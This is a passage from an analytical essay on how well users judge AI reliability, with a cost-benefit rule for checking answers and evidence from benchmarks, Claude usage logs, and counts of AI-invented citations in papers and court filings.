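| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Errors found by checking ten answers at random | 5 on average | 0.3 on average |

The user is 40 points overconfident with the first model and 7 points underconfident with the second, although their behaviour and beliefs are the same. Their AUC is 0.5 in both cases because they are equally sure of every answer. More accurate models can therefore improve average calibration without helping users find the remaining errors. Real users do slightly better, but their AUCs of about 0.6 in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Fernandes and colleagues are not much above chance.

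Users also learn less from spot checks as errors become rarer. Someone who checks ten random answers from the second model has a 73% chance of finding no error. They may then conclude that checking is pointless, which is true for many purposes.

### When does checking pay?

Checking an answer is worthwhile when the chance of error times its cost exceeds the cost of checking:

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from an error that nobody catches, and C is the cost of the check. The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only a share d of errors, the left side becomes p × d × L.

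Suppose checking an answer takes five minutes. With the model that is right half the time, checking saves time on average if an error would waste more than 10 minutes. With the model that is right 97% of the time, it saves time only if an error would waste more than 167 minutes. The user who is always 90% confident uses a threshold of 50 minutes for both models. They therefore check too little with the first model, when an error would waste between 10 and 50 minutes, and too much with the second, when an error would waste between 50 and 167 minutes.

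High stakes can make checking worthwhile even when errors are rare. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case described in Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, a US judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and looking up a case takes five minutes, the check costs $25. With a $5,000 fine at stake, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fake exceeds 0.5%, even before counting the harm to the client or the lawyer's reputation. The check would therefore still be worthwhile with a model whose citations were right 99% of the time.

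A long answer is also more likely to contain an error than a single fact is. If a draft makes 20 separate claims and each has a 97% chance of being right, the draft has a 46% chance of containing at least one mistake. A user might reasonably accept any one claim without checking it and still have good reason to check the whole draft before publishing it.

Picking out doubtful answers still saves time when errors are rare. Suppose three of 100 answers are wrong, each missed error wastes 100 minutes, and each check takes five. Checking every answer would take 500 minutes and save 300, so a user who cannot tell which answers are doubtful is better off checking none and losing 300 minutes. A user who can narrow the search to 20 answers that include two of the three errors spends 100 minutes checking and loses 100 to the missed error, which is 100 minutes less in total than the first user loses.

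### How accurate are current models?

Our 90%-confident user would be underconfident about current models' answers to easy questions, but not to the hardest ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

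The prompts are not a sample of what people ask in everyday life. Kelly and colleagues excluded any starting question that all five models they tested answered correctly in all four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Accuracy on ordinary written questions of similar difficulty is therefore probably higher than these results suggest.

*Humanity's Last Exam* consists of very difficult questions from many academic fields. Claude Fable 5.2, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 74.2% on it with tools. Someone who copied all its answers with 90% confidence would be about 16 points overconfident. On the easy test, the same person would be underconfident by 6 to 8 points with any of the five best models.

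Knowing which questions are hard for the AI would help a user find errors. Suppose someone asks 90 easy questions, which a model gets right 97% of the time, and ten hard ones, which it gets right 74% of the time. The model will make about 2.7 errors on the easy questions and 2.6 on the hard ones. If the user were less confident in all the hard answers than in all the easy ones, their confidence would have an AUC of 0.71, without their judging any individual answer. They could find about half of the errors by checking only the ten hard answers.

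Questions that are hard for people are not always hard for an AI, and easy ones are not always easy for it. A user might wrongly trust a model to count mugs because counting is easy, and wrongly doubt its physics because physics is hard. Past success is also an imperfect guide, since Kelly and colleagues found that models could solve one task and fail a closely related one. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the score for consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so people who use a weaker model may face many more errors than the best models' results suggest.

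#### Do more accurate models give better warnings?

Newer models are not always better at recognising their own errors. To explain this, Yona and colleagues argue that models without search or other tools got better at factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and improved much less at recognising the limits of what they know. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, most leading models in their comparison rarely declined to answer, even though they got many questions wrong.

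If this is right, a newer model will make fewer errors, but its users will have no clearer sign of which answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues want models to express doubt whenever they would probably answer differently if asked again. This would still not flag errors the model makes consistently, which they think only more knowledge can remove.

Web search can supply some of that knowledge, so their argument applies less directly to assistants that use it. But the model still has to detect when a search is needed and choose between its own answer and a source that contradicts it.

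### How often do people check in everyday use?

Surveys and usage logs suggest that people check AI output less when they are more confident in the AI, or when the output looks finished. In 2025, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

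This fits the rule for checking, but the survey could not show whether the workers checked too little. They reported on their own thinking, and nobody graded the work they had done with the AI. If the AI was as reliable as they believed, they saved time and missed little. But they would have given the same survey answers if it was less reliable and they were letting errors through.

Usage logs do not depend on people's memories. For Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), researchers used a model to check 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026 for 11 habits they considered signs of skilled use. In 85.7% of conversations, users built on earlier replies to refine their work instead of accepting the first response.

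The 14.3% figure comes only from conversations with several exchanges. It leaves out anyone who asked one question, copied the reply and closed the window, so the share of people who copy the first answer they get could be higher. Refining an answer is also different from checking it. Someone who asks for a shorter, friendlier version of an email may leave a wrong date in place.

Users who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not, and four times as likely to point out missing context. Some of this difference may come from conversation length, because users have more chances to do either in a longer conversation.

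The most relevant comparison concerns the 12.3% of conversations in which Claude produced something such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool:

| User's behaviour | Difference when Claude produced such an output |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
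| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 points |

People gave Claude more direction and questioned the result less. Zheng and colleagues found a similar combination in a randomised experiment with clarifying questions, whereas the Claude logs only show that the behaviours occurred together. Anthropic suggests that polished output may look as if it needs no checking, and that accuracy may matter less for some of these tasks, such as designing the look of an app.

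The logs also leave out any checking done outside the chat. A programmer who runs Claude's code and a lawyer who looks up a case in another window would both appear to have checked nothing. The researchers did not record whether Claude's answers were correct or how confident the users were. The logs can therefore show that people check finished-looking work less often in the chat, but not that they overrelied on it or were overconfident.

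### Invented citations in scientific papers

Invented citations are unusual among AI errors because researchers can find them afterwards by checking whether the cited papers exist, without knowing what the user asked. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examines 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections. References to nonexistent papers rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and the study conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone.

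Dividing the 146,932 invented references in 2025 by all 111 million references gives 0.13%, but the 111 million come from more than one year, so the share for 2025 must have been higher. If a fifth of the references were from 2025, it would be about 0.7%. Either figure is far below the error rates in the planted-error experiments. But both cover only the errors left in finished papers, and nobody knows how many others the authors caught. The figures therefore don't show how often AI invents references or how often people accept the invented ones.

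Invented references show that many people adopt wrong answers that a quick search would expose. They were especially common in fields that took up AI quickly, in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, and among small teams of early-career researchers. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Under the rule for checking, authors may skip the search because they consider how much an error would harm themselves, which may be close to zero if nobody notices the false reference. The remaining harm falls on readers who try to find the paper.

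### Are fake citations in court becoming less common?

Recorded cases of AI-invented material in court filings fell during 2026, although part of the fall may come from delays in recording them. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the most widely cited count. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert (2026) reported a total of 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

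| 2026 | Cases recorded by 23 November |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
| Fourth quarter, incomplete | 117 |

These add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 on 29 December 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. Even so, at its pace so far, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, roughly half the number in the third.

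Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". Matthew Lee (2026), a barrister who keeps a separate count for the UK, says in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that he had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but still considers it significant. The two views are compatible, since a rare error can seriously harm the people in a case.

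Neither count shows how rare the error is, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Use has probably grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If recorded cases fell while use rose, fake citations per AI-assisted filing have probably fallen faster than the number of recorded cases.

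Other mistakes may not have declined along with invented cases. Hicks notes that AI's legal errors also include arguments that quietly hurt the client. A court can look up a case to check that it exists, but a weak argument built on real cases may never be noticed, like insecure code that runs properly.

The counts also can't show who is most likely to be misled. In the UK collection, 64% of the 100 entries concern people or companies without a lawyer and 18% concern lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures are not comparative error rates, and that some entries are only suspected uses of AI. People without lawyers may appear more often because they use AI more, or because judges examine their citations more closely. They may also find checking harder, because they are less likely to know where to look up a case. Hicks's organisation builds free tools that compare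 citations with court records, which make checking easier and so worthwhile even when an error is less likely.

A fake citation in a court filing is evidence of overreliance, but not good evidence of how confident the lawyer was. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the decisions cited in *Mata v. Avianca*, the two lawyers who had cited them at first stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Lawyers who were sure the cases were real might have done the same, but according to Charlotin's summary, the judge found bad faith and "acts of conscious avoidance", which suggests that these lawyers had doubts and chose not to resolve them.
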